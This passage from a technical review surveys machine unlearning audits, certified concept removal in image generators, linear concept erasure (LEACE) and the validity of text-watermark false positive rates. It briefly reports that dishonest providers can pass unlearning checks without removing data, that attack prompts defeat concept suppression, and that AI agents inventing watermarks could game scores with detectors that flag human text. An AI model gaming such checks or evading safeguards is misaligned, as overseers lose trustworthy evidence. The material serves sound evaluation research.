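If unlearning works, the guesses should be hardly better than chance. Frequent correct guesses give a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, where the pool was a random tenth of the training images.

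| Unlearning method | Does a proof cover this network? | ε is at least | Accuracy on retained / deleted / new images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy training, from Koloskova and colleagues | yes | about 0 | – |
| Further training on retained images | no | 81.5 | 93 / 59 / 53 |
| Training in reverse on deleted images | no | 79.5 | 92 / 59 / 54 |
| Alternating between the two | no | 100 | 92 / 59 / 54 |
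| Estimate based on curvature | only if the loss were convex | 142.5 | 69 / 67 / 51 |

The last method comes with a certificate, but the proof requires a convex loss, which this network doesn't have. It did worse than methods with no certificate. A simple accuracy check would have raised suspicion about it, because the network recognised deleted images almost as well as retained ones. For the other three methods, which are uncertified, accuracy on deleted images was only about five points higher than on new ones, yet the auditor could still tell which images the network had been trained on.

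The contrast with the certified method is less clear than the table suggests. For the uncertified methods, the auditor guessed about 4,500 individual images. The certified method left so little to detect that the auditor needed six large batches instead, and there are only 20 ways to choose three of the six. By the paper's formula, even perfect guesses in all 100 runs would have given a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of only about 3. The test could have refuted a guarantee of $\varepsilon=1$, though it did not, but it could not have refuted one of $\varepsilon=100$. It also sets $\delta$ to zero, unlike the certified method. Koloskova helped develop both the certified method and the audit.

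Such an audit fits the view that only algorithms can be audited. The auditor needs permission to train and unlearn repeatedly, over a thousand times in the certified case, and the audit doesn't show whether a company used the same code on its real model.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, go back to the individual model. They also found that a dishonest provider can pass existing checks of a model's answers without removing anything. Their verifier therefore runs the model from before the request alongside the one from after it and compares the internal activations, the numbers each network computes on the way to an answer. It measures four things for each deleted example:

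- which units in the network become active
- how far the example's internal representation has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours among other examples have changed
- how strongly examples with the same label still cluster around it

The verifier makes the same measurements on retained examples, so it doesn't mistake a general change in the network for unlearning. It accepts the claim if at least two of the four measures changed clearly more for the deleted examples.

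Zhou and colleagues tested the verifier on three image collections and six unlearning methods, two based on retraining and four approximate. It accepted 98.9% of genuine runs that deleted a whole class or person and 94.9% of those that deleted scattered examples. It was worse at detecting incomplete deletion. When retraining excluded only three quarters of the data requested for deletion, the verifier still accepted the result 84% of the time for a class and 65% of the time for scattered examples.

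These accuracy figures measure whether the verifier can detect that an unlearning method was run, not whether the method worked. SCRUB, one of these methods, alternates between training on retained data and reverse training on deleted data, and the verifier accepted about 95% of its runs on scattered examples. Sarmasarkar and colleagues put $\varepsilon$ at 100 or more for a method of the same type. Both results can be correct, because a network can change a lot and still reveal what it once learned.

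### A certificate for image generators

Developers who suppress a concept in an image generator usually test the result with attacks, which are programs that search for prompts that still produce the concept, and report the share of attacks that succeed. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) show in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* how much this success rate depends on the length of the search. They attacked three generators edited to avoid sexual images. With 100 queries, the success rate was 0% for all three, so a developer who stopped there could have truthfully reported that no attack succeeded. With 10,000 queries, it was 8%, 60% and 65%, and still rising.

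Their alternative is a statistical upper bound on how often the concept will reappear. It starts from the embedding of a prompt, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the generator, and makes many variations in a direction associated with the concept. One classifier checks that each variation still expresses the concept, and another looks for the concept in the images. The bound adds up everything that could have gone wrong. For violent images from a generator that nobody had edited, the sum was:

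- 26.8% for variations that failed the check, which the method counts as possible failures
- 15.8% for images in which the classifier saw violence
- 27.1% for the two classifiers' own error rates
- 4% for sampling error

With 99% confidence, then, the true rate was at most 73.7%.

Mansi and colleagues calculated such bounds for all 36 combinations of six editing methods, two generators and three kinds of concept. In 32 of them, the bound was higher than the success rate of every attack they ran. The largest gap was for celebrities, where attacks on one edited generator succeeded between 7% and 13% of the time but the bound was 65%.

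They take such gaps as evidence of risks that attacks miss. The budget experiment supports this, but the gaps could also come from a overly cautious bound, as in the example above, where the classifier detected violence in only 15.8% of images. A bound of 65% means that the method cannot rule out the celebrity reappearing 65% of the time, not that this happens. A fixed set of failed attacks cannot rule it out either.

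In the other four cases, an attack exceeded the supposed upper limit. For artistic styles, for example, one attack succeeded 50.2% of the time against a bound of 42.7%. This doesn't refute the certificate, which concerns an average over variations near ordinary prompts for the concept. The successful attack prompts were barely coherent, and Mansi and colleagues suggest that their method may have missed prompts of that kind. An attacker has no reason to write coherent prompts, so the certificate has the same gap as a certified radius that an attacker can go outside. The stated confidence may also be too high, because the formula assumes independent samples, but the experiment turned 600 prompts per concept into about 138,000 variations.

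### The legal right to erasure

Most papers on unlearning mention the right to erasure, often called the right to be forgotten. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data on grounds such as withdrawn consent or unlawful use. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. A removal certificate is narrower than this right because it covers only the records on a list, not information about the person that occurs elsewhere.

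Certifiably removing a record from a model may not remove the information in it. For example, GPT-2 had memorised Peter W.'s phone number. If three web pages contain the number and a company certifiably removes one of them, the model can still output the number, as could a model retrained without that page. To satisfy Peter, the company would have to find every record that mentions him, which is as impractical here as it was for person-level privacy budgets.

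The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that an AI model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They can order a company that trained a model unlawfully to erase the data or even the model. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete models it had built from users' photographs.

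The Board's test concerns what people can get out of a model, while certified removal concerns where the model's weights came from. Peter's model would fail the test even though its certificate is valid. A model with no certificate might pass if it never learned anything specific about individuals.

Certified removal also assumes that an observer sees only the new model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research in which people who had both the old and the new model used the differences to infer or reconstruct deleted examples. A company can't recall copies of weights it has published, so a deletion request could draw attention to the record that someone wanted to hide. Even perfect retraining doesn't prevent conclusions that other people's data support, and neither does differential privacy.

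### Claims that a dangerous ability is gone

A certificate of data removal is relevant to a request to erase a person's data, but it offers almost no support for a claim that a developer has removed a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon. That claim is about what the model can do. Certifying the removal of one manual shows only that the model resembles one never trained on it. Many other sources may teach the same technique, and a capable model may work it out from general knowledge.

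The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues shows, in a small demonstration, that a network's ability to recognise deleted images is separate from the influence those images have on it. In one version, the deleted images came mostly from classes that the retained images did not include. After reverse training on the deleted images, the network recognised only 2.5% of them, so it had practically lost the ability. Yet the auditor still put $\varepsilon$ at 86 or more, which means clear traces of the data remained. When the deleted images were a random tenth of the collection, the network still recognised 59% of them because it had learned the same classes from other images.

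The two guarantees also differ in whether they still apply after someone modifies the model. Certified removal still holds after further training, provided the deleted data are not used again, because later processing cannot weaken this kind of guarantee. The bound for image generators covers only how one edited model responds to prompts. Anyone with the weights can train the model on new examples of the forbidden concept, and neither guarantee limits what it will then produce. This is a serious limitation for dangerous abilities, because the people a developer most wants to stop may be able to supply those examples themselves.

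## Concept erasure and the linear guarantee

Concept erasure edits the numbers a model computes for each input so that nobody can read a chosen attribute from them. It is a smaller operation than unlearning, which is meant to change what a whole model retains.

A neural network turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, and bases its answer on that list. BERT, a widely used language model, can represent a short biography as 768 numbers. To find out whether those numbers contain information about the person's gender, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts gender from the numbers alone. A successful probe shows that the representation contains this information, but a failed one doesn't show that the information is absent, because a different kind of probe might succeed.

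An employer might want to erase gender from biographies so that a recruitment program can't use it. A hospital that shares representations of X-rays might want to hide the patients' past treatments. Researchers also erase a concept to see how a model's behaviour changes without it.

### Equal averages and zero covariance

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) defines a representation $X$ as linearly guarding an attribute $Z$ if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of $Z$ from $X$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor is a weighted sum of the numbers in $X$ plus a constant, and convex losses include those used in logistic regression and least squares.

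They prove that a representation meets this definition exactly when its average is the same for every value of the attribute. Equivalently, each number $X_i$ has zero covariance with the attribute:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,Z)=E[X_iZ]-E[X_i]\,E[Z]=0$$

One direction of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing each person's representation with their group's average cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If men and women have the same average, the predictor gives everyone the same answer after this replacement, so the original predictor was no better than a constant guess.

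### The smallest change that works

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal. Suppose there are two groups whose averages differ by $\delta$, and let $\mu$ be the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the representation. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the method replaces each $x$ with

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

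The fraction measures how far $x$ lies along the difference between the groups, allowing for correlations among the numbers. Its average is 1 higher in one group than in the other, so subtracting the fraction times $\delta$ from $x$ makes the group averages equal. Among all maps that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, this one achieves linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change to $x$. Once fitted on labelled examples, the map can be applied to unlabelled ones.

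The paper's subtitle is "Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form". "Perfect" means that the method removes all linear information about the concept, though nonlinear information may remain. In a test on BERT's representations of biographies, logistic regression could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The effect on fairness was less stable. Before erasure, the profession classifier's success rates for women and men in the same profession typically differed by 0.198. Erasure reduced the gap to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised it to 0.158. The guarantee still held, because it limits how well a linear predictor can recover gender and does not require equal error rates.

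### Four points with a hidden attribute

A small example shows how much a representation can reveal while meeting the definition. Suppose it consists of two numbers, and the points $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are equally likely. The attribute is their product, $Z=x_1x_2$. Each number averages zero, and

$$E[x_1Z]=E[x_1^2x_2]=E[x_2]=0$$

The same is true of $x_2$, so the covariance is zero. Both groups have their average at $(0,0)$, so LEACE has nothing to subtract and returns the four points unchanged. Its guarantee holds, but multiplying $x_1$ by $x_2$ still gives the correct attribute every time.

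A linear rule that predicts $Z=1$ when $x_1+x_2>1$ and $Z=-1$ otherwise classifies three of the four points correctly, which is better than chance. So a common paraphrase of the guarantee, "no linear classifier can beat chance", is false if it refers to accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns expected convex loss, not accuracy. Logistic regression fitted to these points would give each one a 50% probability of $Z=1$.

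### What a later classifier can leak

People usually erase an attribute before training a classifier for some other task, hoping that the classifier's predictions will then be independent of the attribute. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether this holds for log-linear models, meaning logistic regression for two classes and softmax regression for more.

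A form of protection holds for two classes, but the proof covers only simplified models whose predicted probabilities can take just two values, such as 0.7 and 0.3. If no such model can extract more than a small amount of information about gender from the representation, none can extract more than that from the answers of a two-class classifier that uses the representation. Otherwise, chaining the two models together would produce a simplified model that extracts more than that amount from the representation.

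LEACE's guarantee does not imply the premise of this theorem. On the four points, the rule $x_1+x_2>1$ is a two-class classifier, and the attribute is always 1 when it outputs "yes". A second result assumes a limit on accuracy instead. If men and women are equally common and no linear classifier beats guessing by more than two percentage points, the shares of men and women who receive a "yes" from any such classifier can differ by at most four points.

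The protection can fail when there are more classes. A softmax classifier computes a linear score for each class and then picks the highest, which is a nonlinear step. If each of the four points has its own class, the scores can be $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$, $-x_1+x_2$ and $-x_1-x_2$. At $(1,-1)$, the second class scores 2 and the others score at most 0. The winning class identifies the point, and therefore the attribute. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a softmax classifier that recovers the attribute exists whenever flat boundaries divide the data into regions that each contain only one value of the attribute.

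They also tested this on the biographies, after erasing gender with an older method. Softmax classifiers with four to eight classes recovered gender almost perfectly. The researchers had trained these classifiers to carry gender, as an adversary could, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary profession classifier would leak. Two-class profession classifiers leaked little in practice. Belrose and colleagues mention the problem in a footnote and add that stacking one classifier on another is not a linear setup.

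### Leakage among patients with the same diagnosis

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In the paper's 19,237 X-rays, 39% of patients with a collapsed lung had a tube, compared with about 1% of the others.

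Let $q$ be the share of patients with a collapsed lung. Let $c_1$ be the covariance between representation and tube among those patients, and $c_0$ the same covariance among the others. Between the two groups, the average representation differs by $d$ and the share with a tube differs by $t$. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z)=q\,c_1+(1-q)\,c_0+q(1-q)\,t\,d$$

LEACE sets the left side to zero. Because tubes are more common in one diagnosis than the other, the last term is not zero if the average representation still differs between the diagnoses. The first two terms then have to cancel it, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ can't both be zero. A representation that remains linearly useful for the diagnosis must therefore contain linear information about the tube within at least one diagnosis group.

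He and colleagues scored attackers by how often they ranked a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, so guessing scores 0.5. After LEACE, the best attacker who saw only the representations scored 0.804. The representations still contained information beyond the diagnosis. When the attacker also knew the diagnosis, the score among patients with the same diagnosis was 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. A linear attacker still scored 0.606. An auditor might miss this and conclude that the representations add nothing, because knowing the diagnosis alone would give 0.886, which is higher than 0.804.

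Erasure also made it harder to detect collapsed lungs, the task the hospital wanted to support. A linear detector's score fell from 0.907 to 0.731 on the same scale, while a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897. He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It restored the linear detector's score to 0.865, with about the same leakage among patients who share a diagnosis (0.767). But it gives up the original guarantee and leaves in whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube.

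The damage can be much worse. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, used pictures of land and water birds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appeared on a matching background. Erasing the background with LEACE reduced a classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background from 57% to 14%. When the representation was reworked before erasure to separate the two concepts, accuracy rose to 74%. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that such side effects do not violate the guarantee, which includes no assumption that an unrelated task will survive.

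### New data and later layers

The covariance is exactly zero only on the sample used to fit the eraser. On new data, the estimated averages are slightly off, and the error tends to grow with the number of dimensions relative to the sample size. He and colleagues measured the effect on celebrity photographs, using 85 task-attribute pairs and four image networks.

| Attacker, after LEACE | Score (guessing gives 0.5) |
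|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.500 |
| Linear, tested on new photographs | 0.538–0.554 |
| Neural network, tested on new photographs | 0.863–0.903 |

The result in the first row holds by construction, so an audit that trains and tests a linear probe on the fitting data will pass no matter what else the representation reveals. The second row shows a modest loss and the third shows a very large one, but neither contradicts the theorem.

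The guarantee also covers only the layer where LEACE is applied. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in one property of galaxies. LEACE reduced this to practically zero. After the network's next attention step, which combines information from different parts of the input, a new probe explained 91%, almost the same as without any erasure. The network still had the information it needed to rebuild a linear representation of the property.

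Belrose and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem with a procedure called concept scrubbing. It fits LEACE at the first layer, passes the edited representation to the second, fits LEACE there, and so on through the last layer. Each layer then starts from a linearly guarded representation, though its nonlinear calculations can still use whatever information remains.

### Nonlinear erasure and its assumptions

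An attribute is hidden from every possible predictor only if the representation is statistically independent of it, a much stronger condition than zero covariance. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, train a network to minimise a measure of dependence that can detect nonlinear patterns. With suitable functions for comparing examples, the measure is zero only under independence. To estimate it from a finite sample, they assume that any dependence is smooth. The training problem is also non-convex, so training is not guaranteed to bring the measure to zero. They criticise earlier nonlinear methods that transformed the data and then erased the attribute linearly, because an attacker can look for nonlinear patterns in the transformed data too.

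In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) prove a theorem about erasing an attribute with two networks. One network produces the erased representation, and the other tries to reconstruct the original from that representation and the attribute. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased representation is independent of the attribute, then no predictor can recover the attribute from it and nothing else has been lost. The proof assumes that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, which is rarely true of gender and profession or of chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Simai and colleagues call this assumption idealised and report that small violations did little damage in a simulation.

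The protective half of the theorem adds little, since it assumes independence, which already implies that no predictor can succeed. This is close to the "secure if secure" proofs that Damgård described in cryptography. The theorem's main contribution is to show that nothing else is lost. Whether a trained network has reached independence must be tested, and the method did well in tests. On biographies encoded with BERT, it reduced gender prediction accuracy to about 56%, roughly chance, while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same level of erasure, the two versions of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% and 61%. Simai and colleagues nevertheless warn that too little erasure "can give a false sense of protection".

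Full independence would not have solved the hospital's problem either. In the four-point example, $x_2$ is independent of the product, but if only $x_2$ is published, someone who already knows $x_1$ can multiply the two and recover the attribute. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the task and the attribute are associated, a representation independent of the attribute but still useful for the task must leak the attribute to people who know the task label.

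### LEACE's stated limits and its reputation

Belrose and colleagues say they considered only linear erasure because it is simple and tractable. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no feasible method can block every nonlinear predictor and still preserve useful information. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form. They also wanted concept scrubbing tested on narrower concepts and on models' behaviour.

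In their introduction, they suggest more hopefully that nonlinear methods may not be necessary for erasing concepts from networks, because networks often encode features linearly. The results on celebrity photographs are evidence against this as a general rule, at least when an attacker can train a new network on the erased representations.

Later research papers mostly describe the method accurately. Simai and colleagues say it guarantees linear removal, and He and colleagues advise data holders to "treat linear guarantees as linear". *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) is even more careful, describing its own LEACE result as "reduced held-out linear accessibility, not absence of semantic information".

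Announcements and summaries are looser:

- *Least-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, opened with "Ever wanted to mindwipe an LLM?" before specifying "linearly-encoded information". One reader called it very good news for AI safety. Somebody else in the discussion noted that it still needed work to show how well the method could steer networks in practice.
- *Concept Scrubbing in LLM (LEACE)*, a summary on a learning site, begins by stating that the method "erases a target concept from every layer of a neural network". The word "linearly" appears only in the key points below.
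- SourcePulse's *concept-erasure by EleutherAI*, a description of the software, lists "Provable Concept Removal" and promises "strong assurances for fairness". It does mention linear classifiers, but equal averages are not enough for most definitions of fairness.

EleutherAI, the research group that publishes the software, warns about a variant that uses each person's true label during erasure. Suppose a table lists heights in whole centimetres for equal numbers of men and women, and the men are 13.4 cm taller on average. The variant subtracts 6.7 from every man's height and adds 6.7 to every woman's. The averages now match, but every man's height ends in .3 and every woman's in .7. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* reports that networks trained from scratch on data erased this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

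The same post says ordinary LEACE "should be safe to use in any context" because it does not use the label of the input it edits, and so cannot add information about the attribute. "Safe" here means that erasure won't make the leak worse. A hospital deciding whether to publish its X-ray representations could easily take it to mean that the leak is gone.

### Where a linear guarantee is enough

The guarantee is useful when the same organisation controls both the representations and the model that uses them. If a company fits a linear scoring formula to erased representations and uses nothing else, men and women in the fitting data will have the same average score. The company still has to check whether this holds for new applicants. It also has to check its decisions, since two groups with the same average score can still pass at different rates. Once outsiders receive the representations,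 they can train nonlinear models on them, which the guarantee does not cover.

LEACE is also a good research tool because it changes so little. To study how much BERT relies on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, Belrose and colleagues had to remove only 17 dimensions from a layer. An older method removed 360 and still left some of the information behind. Removing that many dimensions makes it hard to tell whether a drop in performance comes from the missing concept or from general damage.

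They then removed linearly encoded information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. The model therefore relied heavily on this information. A previous erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so an experimenter who used only that method would have overestimated the concept's importance.

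## Watermark detectors and the advertised false positive rate

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words that a detector with the right secret key can test for. A detector's guarantee is usually its false positive rate, the share of unmarked texts that it wrongly flags. A common target is 1%. The meaning of that figure depends heavily on which texts it refers to, just as LEACE's covariance is exactly zero only on the data used to fit it.

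Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark generated text in a machine-readable way. Google's Gemini uses a watermark called SynthID-Text, Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude, and OpenAI introduced one called textGrain in October. Many universities use a service called Turnitin to check essays, and *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog Blopig, lists "does this mean Turnitin finally works?" among academics' questions.

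Older detectors guess from writing style. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that such detectors were much more likely to flag essays by non-native English speakers. A watermark detector instead checks for a match with the key, so its designers can calculate an error rate without collecting samples of human writing. Dao and colleagues tested whether the calculated rate holds for real texts.

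### How a key steers word choice

A language model writes one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and then picking one at random. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" would both be fine, so a random number determines which one the model picks. With a watermark, that number is calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation later and check whether the words match the results.

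The main designs use the key in different ways:

- Green lists. The key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into "green" tokens and the rest, and the model favours green ones. The detector counts them.
- Gumbel-max sampling. The key gives each candidate token $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The model picks the token with the largest $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the probability it assigned to that token. Averaged over keys, each token still wins with probability $p_v$.
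- Tournament sampling, the method behind SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. In a small version, the model draws eight candidates, possibly with repeats, and pairs them off. In each round the key assigns every token a 0 or a 1, the higher number goes through, and chance settles ties. After three rounds one candidate is left. Marked text therefore contains more ones than chance would produce.
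- textGrain. The key shifts the model's probabilities towards certain groups of tokens, within an "entropy budget" that limits how much of the model's randomness the key may use up. As Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) explain in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, some randomness remains even when the key is fixed, whereas under Gumbel-max the key settles every word.

All of these watermarks depend on the model having a real choice between words. Only one token makes sense after "2 + 2 =", for example. Code and mathematics offer fewer such choices than an essay does, so they carry a weaker watermark.

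### From matching words to an error rate

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step, and each token of an unmarked text has an even, independent chance of being green. An unmarked text of 200 tokens should then contain about 100 green ones, and will contain 117 or more slightly less than 1% of the time. Under these assumptions, a detector that flags every 200-token text with at least 117 green tokens has a false positive rate of about 1%. A text's p-value is the probability that an unmarked text would match the key at least as well as it does, and the detector flags a text if its p-value is 1% or less.

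For Gumbel-max, the detector recalculates the number $R_t$ for each of the $T$ tokens in the text and adds up a score:

$$S=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln(1-R_t)$$

If the text is unmarked, $R_t$ should behave like a random number between 0 and 1. Each term then averages 1, and the score follows a known curve, the gamma distribution. An unmarked text of 200 tokens scores about 200 on average and exceeds 234 about 1% of the time. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents Meta's refinement of this method, states that the calculation provides "an exact false positive rate".

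OpenAI's proposed detector for textGrain adds up scores in the same way. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee explain its assumption that the numbers can be treated as random. The key and the preceding words completely determine the numbers, but the function that produces them scrambles its inputs so well that statisticians can make this assumption. It is sound for one text and a freshly drawn key, but a company draws a key once and uses it on a huge number of texts, many of which contain the same phrases.

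### A rate for all keys and a rate for one key

Dao and colleagues give an example in which 90% of possible keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false positive rate over all keys is 1%, so the company can truthfully advertise that rate, even though no single key has it. If the company draws one of the bad keys, its detector will wrongly flag 10% of human texts for as long as it uses that key.

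Let $\mathrm{FPR}(\xi)$ be the false positive rate of the key $\xi$, and let $\alpha$ be the target. The usual guarantee, called marginal validity, is

$$E_{\xi}\big[\mathrm{FPR}(\xi)\big]\le\alpha$$

The 1% false positive rate is averaged over the keys that the company might have drawn, a qualifier missing from the advertised claim. A student accused of using AI would naturally assume that the 1% refers to students' essays. Users need conditional validity, which means that $\mathrm{FPR}(\xi)\le\alpha$ for the key $\xi$ actually in use.

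Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev (2026) drew the same distinction in *AutoMark* with a deliberately bad detector. It uses a key to divide the vocabulary at random into 100 classes and flags any text whose last token belongs to the first class. For any given text, only about one key in a hundred produces a flag. But if the key puts the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing.

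The researchers needed a stricter test because they were using AI agents to invent watermarks, and an agent could have raised its score by designing a detector that flags more human text. A watermark fails the test if more than a small share of its keys exceed the target false positive rate. The versions of Gumbel-max and SynthID used for comparison both failed.

Common phrases cause smaller errors in real detectors. A simple green list depends only on the previous token, and a few tokens such as "the" come before a large share of English words. If the key happens to make common nouns green after "the", almost every English text will contain slightly too many green tokens. If the average share is 51% instead of 50%, the false positive rate doubles to 2% for texts of 200 tokens. It rises to about 4% for texts of 1,000 tokens, because random variation in the share shrinks as texts get longer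 while the bias stays the same.

### A test of 1,000 keys

Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 random keys for each of several watermarks and ran the detectors on public collections of unmarked text. They usually took 10,000 documents from each collection and cut each document to its first 1,000 tokens. The target false positive rate was 1%, and they called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection. A key that met the target would exceed that threshold by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

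| Watermark, with a calculated cutoff | Average rate on web text (%) | Bad keys on web text (%) | Bad keys on Python code (%) | Bad keys on the worst collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 0.89 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 14.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.93 | 10.4 | 11.0 | 14.7 |
| TextSeal | 0.87 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| GaussMark | 1.00 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 17.1 |
| SynthID, simple detector | 0.98 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
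| textGrain, rebuilt | 1.00 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

The false positive rate averaged over keys never exceeded 1% for any scheme on any collection, so these results are consistent with the usual guarantee. The clearest example is GaussMark, which hides its key as noise in the model's weights. Its proof is exact for every possible text, without assuming anything about how people write, but about one key in six was still bad on a collection of chat messages.

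SynthID and textGrain did better because they use the previous four tokens to steer each choice, and any given run of four tokens is rare. When Dao and colleagues lengthened the context of a simplified green list from one token to four, the share of bad keys on web text fell from 11.8% to zero. On Python code it fell only from 8.1% to 1.6%, because programmers paste the same licence notices and templates into many files. Longer contexts also make a watermark easier to remove.

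The evidence against textGrain is therefore fairly mild. Some of its keys had more than twice the target false positive rate on certain collections, but none performed badly on ordinary web text or Wikipedia. The paper's abstract groups textGrain with SynthID as schemes whose failures cause "a significant rate of content" to be wrongly flagged, which seems inconsistent with textGrain's average false positive rate of 1.00%.

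A company can also test its key before using it and draw another if the first is bad, as Dao and colleagues suggest. This helps with green lists, where a key that is bad on one collection tends to be bad on others, so a test on web text gives some warning about code. It helps less with textGrain, where a key's rates on different collections are almost unrelated, and a key that passes on web text could still be one of the 4.4% that are bad on Python.

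### Calibration on web text, detection on Python code

Calibration replaces the calculated cutoff with a measured one. The company runs its detector, with its chosen key, on $n$ texts that it knows to be unmarked. The p-value of a new text $x$ is then

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration texts that match the key at least as well as } x}{n+1}$$

With 10,000 calibration texts and a target of 1%, the detector flags $x$ if fewer than 100 calibration texts match the key at least as well as $x$ does. Because calibration uses the real key, it corrects for a key that matches ordinary text too often. But it requires exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration texts and later texts are alike enough to be shuffled together. Even if that assumption holds, the 1% is an average over possible calibration samples.

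Dao and colleagues calibrated each key on 10,000 pages of web text. Bad keys almost disappeared on other pages from the same source. On Python code, however, calibration raised the share of bad keys from 7.5% to 23.8% for green lists and from 10.9% to 25.3% for TextSeal. Calibration subtracts a key's bias on web text, but the key has a different bias on code. If the two biases are unrelated, subtracting one from the other typically leaves a larger bias on code than the original.

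SynthID has a second, more powerful detector, called Bayesian, which learns from examples how to weigh the evidence. No formula gives its error rate on unmarked text, so it can't do without calibration. The results after calibration on web text were:

| Unmarked texts | Average share wrongly flagged (%) | Bad keys (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.40 | 0.0 |
| Web text from the same source | 1.12 | 0.0 |
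| US patents | 1.29 | 12.6 |
| Scientific papers | 2.04 | 95.3 |
| Technical chat | 7.65 | 100 |
| Enron emails | 10.69 | 100 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.41 | 100 |
| US legal texts | 20.76 | 100 |
| Python code | 34.12 | 100 |

The failure comes from combining the learned Bayesian detector with a cutoff from web text. The watermark itself isn't the cause, because SynthID's simple detector, which averages the ones and zeros, wrongly flagged about 1% of the Python files with or without calibration. An unlucky key can't explain the failure either, because all 1,000 keys failed on five of the collections. The gain in detection was small compared with this failure, since the Bayesian detector found all the marked texts of 1,000 tokens and the simple one found 97.8%.

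Calibrated cutoffs also become less reliable over time. Dao and colleagues set cutoffs on web pages from one year and tested them on pages from later years, between 2013 and 2025. For green lists, Gumbel-max and TextSeal, the share of bad keys grew steadily as the gap between the years widened, and SynthID's Bayesian detector deteriorated fastest. Calibration for image watermarks can similarly fail on unfamiliar kinds of images. After calibration on ordinary photographs, 40.1% of keys for the Tree-Ring watermark were bad on chest X-rays, compared with 4.3% under its calculated cutoff.

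Dao and colleagues conclude that no calibration set can represent all the essays, news, code and translations that a public detector would be used on, and they advise against using calibrated detectors wherever a false accusation would do serious harm. This advice may be too strict for a detector with one narrow use. A university could calibrate on essays that its students wrote before chatbots existed, and recalibrate for each subject. It would need access to the detector's raw scores and would have to watch for changes in how students write.

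### A stricter cutoff from Markov's inequality

For detectors with a calculated p-value, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cutoff. They rely on Markov's inequality, which implies that if people in a room have \$10 each on average, at most a tenth of them can have \$100 or more. Likewise, if the average false positive rate over all keys is very low, few keys can have a high rate.

1. Split the target $\alpha$ in half. One half is for the risk of drawing a bad key, and the other is for false flags from a good key.
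2. Run the detector at a cutoff of $\alpha^2/4$ instead of $\alpha$. By the usual guarantee, the false positive rate averaged over keys is then at most $\alpha^2/4$.
3. Apply Markov's inequality to the share of keys whose rate exceeds $\alpha/2$:

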